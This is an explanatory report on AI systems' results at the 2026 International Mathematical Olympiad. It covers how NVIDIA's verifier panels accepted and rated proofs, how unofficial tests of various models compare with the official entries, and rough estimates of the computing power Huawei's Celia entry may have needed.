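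To test the rule of 16 perfect scores, the team examined 300 proofs from the development problems. It counted a proof as correct if the jury gave it 7 points. The percentages in the paper imply that 123 proofs were correct by this standard and 177 were not, and that the different rules would have accepted the following numbers:

| Verifiers | Perfect scores required | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted |
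|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 8 of 8 | 95 | 56 |
| Reinforcement-learning model | 8 of 8 | 44 | 22 |
| Fine-tuned model | 8 of 8 | 38 | 8 |
| Both trained models (used at the IMO) | 16 of 16 | 23 | 2 |
| Both trained models | 14 of 16 | 50 | 30 |
| Both trained models | 12 of 16 | 85 | 45 |

The rule used at the IMO rejected 100 of the 123 correct proofs, but rejecting a correct proof does much less harm than accepting a wrong one. A correct proof that the panel rejects normally stays near the top of the pool, where the system can revise it or submit it at the end if it finds nothing better. If the panel accepts a wrong proof, the system stops searching on that problem and may submit the wrong proof.

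The general model's checks were also far from independent. If a wrong proof independently had a 50% chance of passing each check, fewer than one of the 177 would be expected to pass eight in a row, but 56 did. The team chose to include many difficult, high-scoring proofs, so the share would be lower among ordinary drafts. Combining the two trained models helped because they made different mistakes. The fine-tuned model accepted eight wrong proofs, and the other rejected six of them.

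### Choosing the proof to submit

A search could end with up to three accepted proofs, one from each model. Each of the three models then marked every accepted proof 16 times on the IMO's scale of 0 to 7, and the system submitted the proof with the highest average of its 48 marks. If two proofs tied, it chose the shorter.

NVIDIA used a different prompt for this stage. The judge first had to determine, from the problem alone, what a complete solution must establish, and reserve at least 4 of the 7 points for the main idea and critical steps. It then assessed what the proof had established. This makes it harder for a long, well-written proof to earn most of the points for routine work.

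### The competition run

The system worked on three problems at a time, which shared its chips. The table gives the resources it had used on each problem at two points: when the submitted proof became available and when the system stopped working on that problem. A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour.

| Problem | Official points | Round of submitted proof | Tokens to proof (millions) | GPU-hours to proof | Tokens at end (millions) | GPU-hours at end |
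|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 5.6 | 12 | 218 | 459 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 227 | 479 | 318 | 670 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 106 | 241 | 641 | 1,388 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 20 | 43 | 231 | 487 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 36 | 77 | 253 | 534 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 312 | 613 | 650 | 1,246 |
| Total | 30 | | 707 | 1,464 | 2,310 | 4,785 |

The system had found all six submitted proofs after 707 million tokens and 1,464 GPU-hours of writing, checking and revising. By the end of the two sessions, it had used more than three times as much of both. Some of the extra computation went to finishing rounds already under way. On Problem 1, for instance, a proof passed all its checks after 5.6 million tokens, but the full round took 218 million. Most of the rest went to Problems 3 and 6, where the system kept searching until the deadline.

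The four proofs that earned full marks all passed final selection within 76 minutes of the start of their sessions, and the proofs of Problems 3 and 6 passed within 100 minutes. The system found nothing better in the almost three hours that remained in each session.

### Why the verifiers overrated Problems 3 and 6

The verifiers' total of about 32 was only two points above the official total. The four solved problems account for 28 points, so the verifiers gave the proofs of Problems 3 and 6 roughly 4 points out of 14, while the graders gave them 2.

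The verifiers had also found faults in both proofs. An accepted proof would have ended the search, but the searches on these problems ran until the deadline, so apparently neither proof ever received 16 perfect scores from the panel. The system submitted them because they were the best it had, but it overestimated how close they were to complete.

Some of this could come from the scoring scale. A generally correct proof with small errors scores 0.5, which becomes 3.5 on a 7-point scale, whereas an IMO grader may give 1 point to a proof that lacks the hard step. But the jury of outside models marked from 0 to 7, was told to reward only what a proof established, and also gave about 32, so Moshkov and colleagues suspected a shared blind spot rather than random noise in one set of scores. Two proofs are little evidence, but the explanation fits what is known about model graders.

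One likely cause is that neither panel had the marking scheme or a reference solution. A verifier without these has to identify the hard step and check whether the proof carries it out. On Problem 3, for example, a verifier that tests Xiang's flawed step-by-step strategy on a few small cases will find nothing wrong, while a grader who knows about the flaw will look for it immediately. Moshkov and colleagues do not say whether NVIDIA's proof used this strategy.

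The models were also probably trained on similar texts, so the model checking a proof may be prone to the same false steps as the model writing it. Two of NVIDIA's three proof-writing models were also its verifiers. Using another company's model is not a complete solution, because the jury's models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and made much the same mistake.

Researchers from Huawei's Foundation Model Department and two Hong Kong universities measured how well models grade proofs (Ospanov, Feng et al., 2026, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*). They inserted subtle errors into correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 test proofs that human experts marked. They measured agreement between graders on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Two human experts reached 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution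 and a marking scheme, and the best result without them was 0.53.

Some of the models were also much too generous. With the full information and a majority vote over 16 attempts, Kimi-K2.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-27B gave between 1.4 and 2.2 points too many on average, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.6 too few. Voting itself improved agreement by only about 5% over a single attempt, which is what one would expect if a model tends to repeat its mistakes. (The researchers also used a setting that makes a model's answers vary little.)

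Ospanov and colleagues got better results by having a model write a defence of every possible mark from 0 to 7 and then judge which defence was fairest. Their method needs a reference solution, so an agent could not use it during a live Olympiad. The work came out in October, three months after the perfect score. It does not describe Celia, but it shows that a group at Huawei considered proof checking an unsolved problem at that time.

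People or a proof checker can catch mistakes that models share. Hasan and colleagues had a different model audit each of their 2026 proofs, and three past IMO medallists then reviewed the audits. Human review is useful for measuring a system after a contest but would break a ban on human help during one. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses only software. One model writes the proof, and a second reviews the finished text without seeing the first model's reasoning, which could mislead it. The proof must also pass a check in the proof checker Lean, which would expose a false step that both models had missed.

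### Storing proved lemmas

The systems of NVIDIA and of Huang and Yang pass whole proofs from one round to the next. Intern-S1-MO, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, stores lemmas instead. Gao, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Long-horizon Reasoning Agent for Olympiad-Level Mathematical Problem Solving*. They designed it for problems that need more reasoning than fits in a model's context. They also wanted to correct language models' tendency to give a premature, wrong final answer when they are running out of tokens.

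In each round, one part of the system works on the problem and may stop with partial progress. Another part extracts any lemmas the first has proved and leaves out the failed attempts. A verifier checks each lemma several times, and the share of checks it passes becomes its confidence score. The next round starts with the problem and the stored lemmas. Once the system has a full proof, it revises the proof in response to a verifier's criticisms, much as the other systems do.

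On Problem 6 of 2026, for example, a useful lemma would be that a term divisible by a prime larger than a₁² adds no new condition. A system that had proved this in one round could show in the next that the sequence must repeat, without redoing the argument about large primes. A false lemma in the store can introduce errors into every later round, so the system checks lemmas before reusing them. A lemma is also easier to check than a complete proof.

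The store let Intern-S1-MO use about 512,000 tokens on a problem, eight times the 64,000 its model could handle at once. It scored 26 out of 35 on the five non-geometry problems of the 2025 IMO, with four attempts allowed and the team's own automatic marking. It also took part officially in the 2025 Chinese Mathematical Olympiad, under the students' time limit, and human experts gave it 102 points out of 126, above the gold cutoff of 78. For that contest, it ran 256 parallel searches on each problem for up to 12 rounds, followed by up to 24 rounds of revision.

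Gao and colleagues also added the parts of the system one at a time and tested each version on a set of Chinese competition problems worth 260 points:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| One round only | 178.0 |
| Several rounds with stored lemmas | 201.7 |
| Confidence scores for the lemmas added | 203.0 |
| Checking and revision of the final proof added | 215.2 |
| Reinforcement learning added | 232.4 |

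The confidence scores added only 1.3 points, far less than the stored lemmas or the checks on the final proof did. False lemmas may have been rarer than the designers feared, or the system may have recovered from them in later rounds.

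## Other AI scores on the same six problems

Celia shares its official score of 42 with RedNote's dots-note-3.0. At least five other AI systems have got full marks in unofficial tests, but the testers marked the proofs differently and allowed different numbers of attempts.

In the table below, "later" means a run on the problems after they became public, without IMO graders.

| Type | System | Score | Marked by | Limit on time or length | Human involvement |
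|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | Celia | 42 | IMO graders | Deadline, length not given | Not stated |
| Official | dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO graders | Deadline, length not given | Banned |
| Official | NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 30 | IMO graders | 4.5 hours per three problems | Not stated |
| Later | Four models tested by Deedy Das | 42 each | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Later | Claude Opus 5 without an agent | 42 | Three models, plus human experts for a quarter of the proofs | 256,000 tokens per attempt | Not stated |
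| Later | Eight models in the Cline agent | 16 to 42 | Two models, plus a third if they disagreed | Not stated | Staff fixed software faults and counted the best attempts |
| Later | Five models in the AutoFyn agent | 29.7 to 42 | Another model, with a review by three past medallists | Preset time and number of rounds | None during the runs |
| Later | Humanize agents with GPT-5.6 Sol or Kimi K3 | 6 of 6 problems | The proof checker Lean | Preset resource limit | Not stated |

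### The official entries

RedNote entered dots-note-3.0, which Chen describes as a beta version and the lightest of the three models in the dots3 family, which also includes jazz and aria. RedNote promised to release it as open source "in the near future". Its system also used tools, so the score reflects the model and tools together.

There may have been other official entrants, since a company has little reason to publish a poor score and the IMO does not seem to have released a list of AI results. AFP suggested on 23 July that other labs might announce scores within days, but no official 2026 score from Google or OpenAI seems to have appeared. The lack of an official score is little evidence that a lab's model is weak, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has scored 42 in several later tests.

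### Deedy Das's test

The first widely reported unofficial scores came from Deedy Das, a partner at the American investment firm Menlo Ventures. Das wrote on LinkedIn that four models had each scored 42 on the 2026 problems, and concluded that "the frontier of AI has officially moved well past IMO math". AFP identifies one of the models as Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and says the others came from OpenAI, Anthropic and the startup Axiom Math.

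AFP's report does not mention who marked the proofs, how many attempts each model had, how long the runs took, or what they cost. Das also has a possible conflict of interest, because Menlo Ventures invested in Axiom Math's first funding round, according to *Axiom Math's AI system solves unsolved problems and advances automated proofs*. On its own, the test is weak evidence. Better documented tests support the claim for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but give mixed results for Kimi K3.

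### A perfect score without an agent

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a test in which the model worked without an agent or tools. Anthropic gave it each problem with an instruction to write a rigorous, self-contained proof, and allowed up to 256,000 tokens per attempt. If an attempt reached this limit, Anthropic reran the problem with a setting that makes the model think for less time, which was necessary for one of the solutions.

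Anthropic collected four solutions to each problem. A model wrote a marking rubric for each problem, and Anthropic checked the rubrics against published solutions. Three models then judged every solution independently. A solution passed only if all three accepted it, and all 24 passed. Human experts also marked one solution to each problem, selected by Anthropic in advance, and gave all six full marks.

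Two of the three judges were Anthropic's own models, and the company arranged the human marking. But luck is an unlikely explanation for 24 correct solutions out of 24, since a model with a 90% chance of success on each attempt would get them all right only about 8% of the time. The problems were probably also new to the model, because the Olympiad took place in July 2026 and Anthropic had used papers from June 2026 for another mathematics test to avoid overlap with the training data.

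Claude Opus 5 got a perfect score with a single attempt at each proof, which shows that doing so no longer requires an elaborate agent. NVIDIA's system made at least 384 attempts at every problem and scored 30.

### Eight models in one agent

Cline, which makes a coding agent, ran eight models on the six problems. It gave each model a single tool, for submitting a solution, and told the models not to use the internet. It later checked the logs for browsing. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 graded the proofs without being told which model had written them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled any disagreements. The graders had a rubric and reference solutions, including some in Lean.

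| Model | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 30 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 7 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 30 |
| GLM 5.2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 21 |
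| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 16 |

Cline counts 30 points as gold, since the cutoff was 29. The three models with 30 points each completely solved only Problems 1, 4 and 5, for 21 points, and got the other nine from partial credit on Problems 2, 3 and 6.

IMO graders would probably have given the three models fewer points. On Problem 6, Cline's graders gave four of the eight models 2, 3 or 4 points, while all 42 students on the seven national teams discussed earlier got 0, 1, 6 or 7. With one point for each unfinished proof, the three models would each have scored 24, enough for silver. GLM 5.2 solved the same three problems but got no points for the rest, which put it in the bronze range.

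Cline also made several attempts with every model and counted the best score on each problem, which can raise a model's total a lot. A model with a 50% chance of solving each of two hard problems will solve both on the first try 25% of the time. With four attempts at each problem and only the best marks counted, it will get full marks on both about 88% of the time. NVIDIA's system also made many attempts, but it had to choose one proof per problem before any official grader saw them, while Cline chose after the marking.

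### Formal proofs of the six problems

Axiom Math's AxiomProver translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and searches for a proof that a computer can check, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). It had already solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, a competition for university students.

Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, so if Das tested AxiomProver, the 42 presumably stands for six accepted proofs at 7 points each. Lean's acceptance is good evidence that a proof is valid, if the Lean statement matches the official problem. Zhang and colleagues note that Axiom's public release of its Putnam work contains the proofs but not a full description of the system.

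Zhang and colleagues tested their open-source system, Humanize Olympiad Agents, on Axiom Math's Lean versions of the 2026 problems. The system has a separate writer and reviewer, and the writer can search a wiki of lemmas from earlier accepted proofs. A program called Comparator checks in Lean that the writer proved the given theorem, used only permitted axioms, and made no invalid step.

The check on axioms is necessary because Lean lets a user declare any statement an axiom and then rely on it. For Problem 6, a user could declare as an axiom that the sequence always repeats, then "prove" the theorem in one line. The code would compile, but Comparator would reject it.

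The system solved all six problems with GPT-5.6 Sol, and again with Kimi K3, whose weights are public. The scoring gave no partial credit, so a proof with one missing step would have scored 0.

The formal exam differed somewhat from the one in Shanghai. Problems 3, 4 and 5 ask contestants to find an answer as well as prove it, so a formal version that included the answer would be easier. In other ways the formal exam is harder, because Lean requires steps that an IMO grader would let a contestant skip.

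Kimi K3 got a perfect score here but 35 points in Cline's test, where it failed to finish Problems 2 and 6. Humanize gave the model repeated criticism and a reliable check on its proofs, which Cline's simpler setup lacked. This could explain the difference, although the two tests also used different versions of the problems.

### The same models in different agents

The AutoFyn study measured more directly how much an agent can add. Hasan and colleagues ran each of five models through its provider's website, in the provider's coding agent, and in AutoFyn, an agent from SignalPilot Labs, where most of the team works. The problems came out after every model's training cutoff.

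AutoFyn works in rounds. In each round, a coordinating agent sends other agents to explore approaches, plan a proof, write it and review it. The system then saves the useful findings to files and closes the session. The next round starts with an empty context and reads those files, so the model doesn't have to work through a long record of earlier attempts.

AutoFyn tests proofs by trying to refute them. It looks for counterexamples in small cases and uses algebra software to check calculations. Even if it finds no error, the proof may still have a gap.

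In the final marking, a proof got 7 points only if it was complete, and 0 if any essential step was unproved. The model audits and the medallists' review took place after the runs, so the agents could not use the marks to improve their work.

The technical report compares the coding agents with AutoFyn:

| Model | Score in provider's coding agent | Score in AutoFyn | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 20.7 (Zcode) | 32.0 | 11.3 |
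| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0 (Claude Code) | 34.7 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.3 (Claude Code) | 29.7 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0 (Codex) | 42.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.0 (Claude Code) | 42.0 | 0 |

The scores of the three weaker models are averages of three runs. GLM 5.2 gained the most, rising from the bronze range to gold without any change to the model. It also overtook Claude Sonnet 5, which had scored higher in its own coding agent. GLM 5.2's starting score of 20.7 in a simpler setup is close to the 21 that Cline found.

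None of the three weaker models solved Problem 3 in any of their 18 runs, nine of which used AutoFyn. The maximum score without any points on Problem 3 is 35. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 34.7 with AutoFyn, which suggests that the agent helped it earn nearly all the points it was capable of earning.

The gains do not show which part of AutoFyn was responsible. Hasan and colleagues point out that the agents differed in running time, tools, access to outside information and the number of agents working together. A coding agent with AutoFyn's time allowance might also have done better. Any system that could search the web might have found a solution posted since July. GPT-5.6 Sol's two-point gain is too small to mean much, especially since it does not seem to come from repeated runs.

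### How much official marking adds

NVIDIA's entry is the only one in the table with published marks from both IMO graders and other models. The models gave it two more points than the IMO graders did, and Moshkov and colleagues found that both points came from the two problems the system did not solve.

Official marking therefore matters most for scores that include a lot of partial credit, such as the 30s in Cline's test. Two more points would have turned a 27 into a gold. A score of 42 includes no partial credit, so it can be wrong only if the graders accept a flawed proof as complete. Model graders make this mistake, but it should be less common under strict rules like Anthropic's, which required three judges to agree. The human experts found no errors in the six proofs they marked.

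One way to measure the remaining risk is to have people and models mark the same proofs separately, as Leang and colleagues did with Magenta's solutions to the 2026 problems. The model grader, Codex, had several published solutions for comparison. The human grader, a former IMO medallist, had access to national teams' predictions of their scores, which indicate how the official graders were likely to mark partial solutions.

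Official entry also prevents some kinds of selection. An official entrant had to submit by a deadline and could not run the exam ten times and announce the best total. Someone testing a model unofficially can do this, or can leave a model's bad result unreported. However, official marking does not verify a company's methods or computing power, as the IMO's president acknowledged in 2025 remarks reported by Scientific American.

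Huawei's 42 is thus better established than any of the unofficial scores. Those scores also make Huawei's result easier to believe, since several other developers' models could solve the same problems within weeks of the contest.

### Credit for the model and the agent

In the AutoFyn study, the choice of model affected scores more than the choice of agent. The best and worst models were 21.3 points apart in the providers' coding agents and 12.3 points apart in AutoFyn. Changing the agent added at most 11.3 points to any model's score.

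Weaker models also gained more from a good agent in *LongHarness Bench* (2026), which tested models on tasks involving long texts and programs instead of olympiad problems. The best agent for GLM-5.3, a newer relative of GLM 5.2, raised its accuracy from 9.5% to 42.5%, but GPT-5.6 Sol improved only from 60% to 68%. An unsuitable agent can lower a model's score. On a task that involved finding an unusual memo, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44% on its own, 100% with one agent and 10% with another.

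Strong models may gain little from an agent on the Olympiad simply because they have few points left to win. An agent can help a great deal on harder problems. On Lean-Eval, a set of 304 research-level tasks in formal mathematics, Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 solved 112 tasks in its official result and 251 with Humanize.

Huawei credits Celia's result to an agent system, but these comparisons suggest that the unnamed model inside it was probably strong as well. Problem 3 is the best evidence. None of the three weaker models solved it with AutoFyn, and NVIDIA's much larger search also failed. It seems more likely that Huawei's model could already solve Problem 3 at least occasionally, perhaps after extra training for contests, and that the agent made success more reliable, than that Huawei started with a model of that level and built an agent that did something neither of these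 systems could. Kimi K3 solved the problem in Cline's simple setup, so the ability was not limited to the most powerful closed models.

Huawei could help show how much the agent contributed by publishing the model's score without it. If the model alone scored 41, the agent would have added only one point, but if it scored 25, the agent would have added 17 and been the more impressive part of the entry.

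Among the official results known so far, Celia is tied for first place with dots-note-3.0 and 12 points ahead of NVIDIA's system. Ranking Celia among all the AI systems of mid-2026 is much harder, because a system that barely manages six proofs gets the same 42 points as one that could solve far harder problems. Its Olympiad score therefore doesn't show whether it is better or worse at mathematics than GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.

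## How much computing power a perfect score takes

Huawei has not published how many tokens Celia generated for its six proofs, how long it ran, which chips it used, or how many. The only source on the hardware seems to be Daily News, the machine-written site that also names openPangu 2.0 Pro as Celia's model. The site presents the perfect score as evidence that advanced models can run entirely on Huawei's Ascend processors. Huawei probably used its own chips, but it does not seem to have said so.

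There is also no sign that the IMO limited entrants' computing power. AFP mentioned only a time limit, and Moshkov and colleagues, who described NVIDIA's computing in detail, do not mention a cap. Celia could therefore have run on a few dozen chips or on thousands.

Rough estimates are still possible if Celia ran on openPangu 2.0 Pro. The model's size determines how much computation each token takes, and better-documented systems give some idea of how many tokens six proofs might require.

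### The cost of a token

To produce a token, a language model mostly multiplies numbers by its weights and adds up the results. Each active weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens.

OpenPangu 2.0 Pro has 18 billion active parameters, which makes 36 billion operations per token.

In Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5, each successful attempt used at most 256,000 tokens, so a full set of six proofs took at most 1.54 million. NVIDIA's official entry generated 707 million tokens, about 460 times that limit, before it had all six of its submitted proofs. At openPangu's number of operations per token, the low count comes to about 5.5 × 10¹⁶ operations and the high count to about 2.5 × 10¹⁹.

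Celia could fall outside this range. Only a very capable model can get full marks with a single attempt at each problem, and openPangu 2.0 Pro may not be that capable. NVIDIA's system scored 30 points with 707 million tokens, and more searching helped only a little. After the deadline, it used another 610 million tokens on Problem 6 to reach the proof that independent mathematicians marked at 4 points, and it made no progress on Problem 3. A model at Nemotron's level might need several billion tokens for a perfect score, or might never get one.

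### What the formula omits

The formula's largest omission is the computation for attention. Suppose a model has 60 layers, each with 64 attention heads and 128 numbers in every key and value. Attending to one earlier token then takes about 2 million operations across all layers. After 100,000 tokens, ordinary attention would need about 200 billion operations for each new token, more than five times the 36 billion in the formula. If every layer used only 2,048 earlier tokens, the total would be 4 billion. OpenPangu's sparse and sliding-window layers keep the omitted computation closer to 4 billion, although the indexer still has to score all the earlier tokens.

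The formula also leaves out reading, although a verifier must process a whole draft before writing a verdict. In NVIDIA's first round, each of 384 proofs gets 16 checks, for a total of 6,144 per problem. If a problem and its proof came to 3,000 tokens, the verifiers would read about 18 million tokens, compared with the 218 million the system generated on Problem 1. The program can also process a proof once and reuse the result for several checks, so reading probably adds less than a tenth.

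Smaller costs include running tools and checking guesses from multi-token prediction that turn out to be wrong.

Training takes far more computation than any of this. Each token requires about three times as much arithmetic in training as in generation, because the program also has to calculate how to adjust each weight. Pretraining openPangu on 34 trillion tokens therefore took 6 × 18 billion × 34 trillion, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. A search that generated 707 million tokens, as NVIDIA's did, would need about 1/140,000 as many.

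### From operations to chip-hours

evokernel-specs' *昇腾 910B*, a third-party table of hardware specifications, lists a peak of 320 trillion operations per second for the Ascend 910B in 16-bit arithmetic, and marks the figure as the vendor's claim. At that speed, 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations would take one chip 22 hours.

No real workload reaches the peak. Huawei's engineers achieved 30% of it when they trained an earlier model on about 6,000 Ascend chips, according to *Pangu Ultra MoE*. At that rate, the larger search would take one chip 74 hours and the smaller one about ten minutes.

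Generating text usually uses a chip less efficiently than training does, because the chip has to fetch the weights from memory. The 910B can read 1,600 gigabytes per second. If each weight takes one byte, fetching openPangu's 18 billion active weights takes about 11 milliseconds, but the arithmetic for one token takes only 0.11 milliseconds. A chip working on a single proof would be idle about 99% of the time. Working on many proofs at once is more efficient, because several tokens can use the same weights each time the chip fetches them. This helps less with a mixture of experts, where different tokens often need different weights.

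Huawei's measurements include these losses. Its technical report, as summarised by 智东西, gives 1,326 tokens per second per chip for openPangu 2.0 Pro, with a context of 128K tokens and 20 milliseconds between the tokens of any one text. That is about 48 trillion useful operations per second, or 15% of the 910B's peak, but 智东西 does not specify which Ascend chip Huawei tested. According to 张, in *深耕根技术 跃升智能化 华为重磅亮相2026世界智能产业博览会*, the cards in Huawei's 384-card supernode, a cluster that works as one large machine, each have a peak of up to 800 trillion operations per second. On those cards, the same speed would be 6% of the peak.

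NVIDIA's entry provides a more pessimistic estimate, based on a real Olympiad run. It used 2.31 billion tokens and 4,785 GPU-hours, or 134 tokens per second per chip. With 55 billion active parameters, that is about 15 trillion operations per second. The rate may be low partly because many chips are nearly idle while the last long attempts in a round finish. The same rate of useful arithmetic would be 4.6% of the 910B's peak, and at that rate Celia's chips would have needed 479 hours for the 707 million tokens.

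The table applies all three rates to the low token count and to NVIDIA's search at two points. Results are in Ascend chip-hours unless marked as minutes.

| Tokens generated | Operations | At 30% of the 910B's peak | At Huawei's reported speed | At the arithmetic rate of NVIDIA's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.54 million (six single attempts) | 5.5 × 10¹⁶ | 10 minutes | 19 minutes | 1.0 |
| 707 million (NVIDIA, up to its submitted proofs) | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 74 | 148 | 479 |
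| 2.31 billion (NVIDIA, whole run) | 8.3 × 10¹⁹ | 241 | 484 | 1,566 |

The choice of rate changes the estimate by a factor of six or seven, while the number of tokens changes it by a factor of hundreds. Huawei could therefore remove most of the uncertainty by publishing how many tokens Celia generated.

None of these amounts is large for a company like Huawei. The 910B draws up to 400 watts, so the chips themselves would use up to about 59 kilowatt-hours over 148 chip-hours, roughly the capacity of an electric car's battery.

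### Why one chip is not enough

Even if the smallest estimates are right and the total computation equals ten minutes on one chip, openPangu 2.0 Pro would need several chips to hold its weights. It has 505 billion of them, which take up 1,010 gigabytes at two bytes each. A 910B has 64 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 16 chips. At one byte each, they would just fit on eight, with almost no space left for the cache of earlier tokens. For its older 718-billion-parameter model, Huawei specifies at least 32 cards of 64 gigabytes, according to 昇腾社区.

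Suppose Huawei made a single attempt at each problem on a group of 32 chips, working on three problems at a time. At openPangu's best reported speed of 9.55 milliseconds per token, an attempt of 256,000 tokens would take 41 minutes. All six problems would take two such sessions, or 44 chip-hours, even though a busy system could produce the same tokens in about 19 minutes of one chip's time. The rest of the group's capacity would be idle unless Huawei used it for other work, such as more attempts, which would add almost no chip time at these sizes.

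### Trading chips for time

With enough chips, an agent can make all its attempts at the same time. If an attempt takes half an hour and has a 1% chance of success, nine attempts in a row fill the 4.5 hours that NVIDIA had for each session and give about a 9% chance of at least one correct proof. Running 384 attempts at once gives a 98% chance after half an hour, if the attempts are independent. The agent still has to recognise the correct proof, but the main constraint is now the number of chips the company has, not the time limit.

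NVIDIA has not published the size of its cluster, but its figures allow an estimate. The three searches of the first session used 2,517 GPU-hours in total, and those of the second 2,268. Dividing by 4.5 hours gives an average of 559 chips in the first session and 504 in the second. The cluster was probably somewhat larger, unless every chip was in use the whole time. A single chip would have needed 199 days for the whole run.

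NVIDIA used much of that capacity to get proofs faster and to work on the two problems its system failed to solve. The system used 491 GPU-hours to reach its full-mark proofs of Problems 1 and 2, and 120 for Problems 4 and 5. In principle, about 109 chips could have found the first two proofs within 4.5 hours, and about 27 could have found the other two. But NVIDIA could not know in advance which searches would succeed.

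Huawei's reported speed for openPangu implies a smaller cluster. One Ascend chip would generate about 21 million tokens in 4.5 hours. To match NVIDIA's search up to the submitted proofs, Huawei would need 16 or 17 chips in each session, barely more than it needs to hold the model. Matching the whole search would take about 55 chips. If the speed per chip stayed the same, a full 384-card supernode could generate 707 million tokens in 23 minutes. 凤凰网科技 reported that Yu mentioned a shortage of computing power, but that would not have been much of an obstacle at this scale.

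Extra chips help less when one step depends on another. An agent cannot revise a draft before it has written and checked it. If a draft takes 100,000 tokens and a check takes 30,000, a round at 20 milliseconds per token lasts 43 minutes, so only six fit into 4.5 hours. A thousand more chips would allow more drafts in each round but not a seventh round. At 9.55 milliseconds per token, 13 rounds would fit. Reaching that speed normally means running fewer texts on each chip, so the company has to choose between more attempts and more rounds of revision.

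### Huawei's speed claims

If openPangu 2.0 Pro has twice its rivals' throughput per card, as claimed in Daily News, the estimates would change only modestly. Celia would need half as many chips as a rival to generate the same number of tokens, or could make twice as many attempts on the same chips. Doubling the attempts may add little, as NVIDIA found with a single model. Higher throughput also doesn't change how many tokens a correct proof takes. Open Source For You notes that no independent benchmarking organisation has verified Huawei's performance figures.

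Huawei has since reported much faster generation on a newer chip, the Ascend 950. According to 网易's *openPangu首发昇腾950低精度训练，全面解锁国产算力潜力* (2026), published on 2 December, the openPangu team cut the time per token for a single request to 1.77 milliseconds, with an average of 2.03 in realistic use. If openPangu 2.0 Pro could sustain 1.77 milliseconds per token throughout a proof, an attempt of 256,000 tokens would take less than eight minutes instead of 41, and 4.5 hours would allow about 70 rounds of drafting and checking instead of 13.

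The team achieved part of the gain by using four bits per number, instead of the usual 16, for the weights, intermediate results and cache, so the chip has much less data to move. 网易 reports a loss of accuracy below 1% on coding and agent tests but gives no result for proofs. The same team trained the 505-billion-parameter model on 1,024 of the new chips at 51% utilisation, well above the 30% assumed in the table, but the 51% is also a figure for training.

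These results came out more than four months after the Olympiad, and Huawei has not said that Celia had access to the Ascend 950 in July.
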